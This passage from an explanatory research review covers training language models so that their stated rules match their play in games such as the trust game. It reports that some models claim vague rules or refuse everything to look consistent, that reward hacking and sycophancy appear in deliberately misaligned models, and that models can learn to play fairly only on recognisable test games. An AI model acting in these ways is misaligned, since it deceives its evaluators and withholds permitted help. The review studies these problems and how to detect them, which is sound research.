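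Training for agreement also rewards vague rules. The models often came to report that they follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, which hardly any response contradicts. A model can also be perfectly consistent by claiming to refuse everything and then doing so. Pres, Ruis and colleagues countered these problems with the structured question, a penalty for needless refusals, and a jury of judges with different ethical outlooks, who were expected to disagree about a vague rule.

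The training cases also limit which parts of a model's stated rules can be tested. Qwen3-8B refused so rarely that the training data had almost no cases that tested the refusal part of its rules. The trust game has the same problem if the first player is a program that always sends money and never cheats, because training against that program can't distinguish "I always return the money" from "I return it unless the other player has cheated me".

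### Agreement on the tested questions only

Searches found no study that trains a model to keep its stated rule and its play consistent, then tests it both on complete plans and move by move. *Self-CTRL* was tested on new categories of request, but only with single requests, not games.

The closest evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who also trained models to predict how a long conversation would turn out if somebody edited an earlier turn. This improved GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about single answers, but made Qwen3-8B worse. Some of what models learn from long interactions can therefore carry over to single questions. Zeng and colleagues don't report testing the reverse, which matters to a developer who trains on one-shot questions and deploys the model in conversations.

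Consistency training could in principle directly address the effect of presentation. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes it as training a model to behave alike across related prompts, often by using its answer to one prompt as the target for the others. Researchers have used it to reduce sycophancy and to make models harder to trick into harmful answers. In the trust game, the model's answer to the advance question could be the target when training it on the live question.

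A drawback of consistency training is that the model also learns any flaws in the target it is trained to match. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven such methods to 108 models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but made sycophancy worse. Some differences between advance and live answers are also sensible, for instance when the other player can read the advance answer, and training them away would make the model play worse.

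How a model is trained seems to affect whether it learns a rule or a set of answers. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to copy fixed target answers tend to memorise the surface form of the training prompts, while models trained on their own fresh responses generalised better. Zeng and colleagues similarly found that copying correct answers gave no reliable benefit on other types of question, while rewarding correct predictions often helped. In *Would this change your answer?*, models trained to predict how edits to a prompt would change their answers also improved in a different setting, where the prompt contained a hint. The researchers knew of no earlier training of this kind that had carried over to an entirely new setting.

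A developer might also train a model, deliberately or not, to recognise well-known games and play them fairly. Chen and colleagues propose that testers draw payoffs, stories and settings from a range too large to memorise, and that they be suspicious of fair play that doesn't respond to payoffs. Testers need the model's stated policy to interpret such play. A model that says it always returns the money is consistent if it does so whatever the payoffs, but the same behaviour would contradict a rule such as "I return the money unless keeping it pays much more".

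The most direct way to check whether training has brought statement and behaviour into line is to leave one presentation out of the training. Suppose that a model's stated and actual return rates differ by 40 percentage points, both when it answers in advance and when it plays live. If the developer trains it only on advance questions, and the gap falls to 5 points there but only to 35 in live play, the model has mostly learned to answer advance questions. If the live gap also falls to about 5 points, and stays there with new payoffs and a new story, the training has probably affected the rule itself. The developer should also run a copy without this training through the same live games, because changes in payoffs or story can shift the gap on their own.
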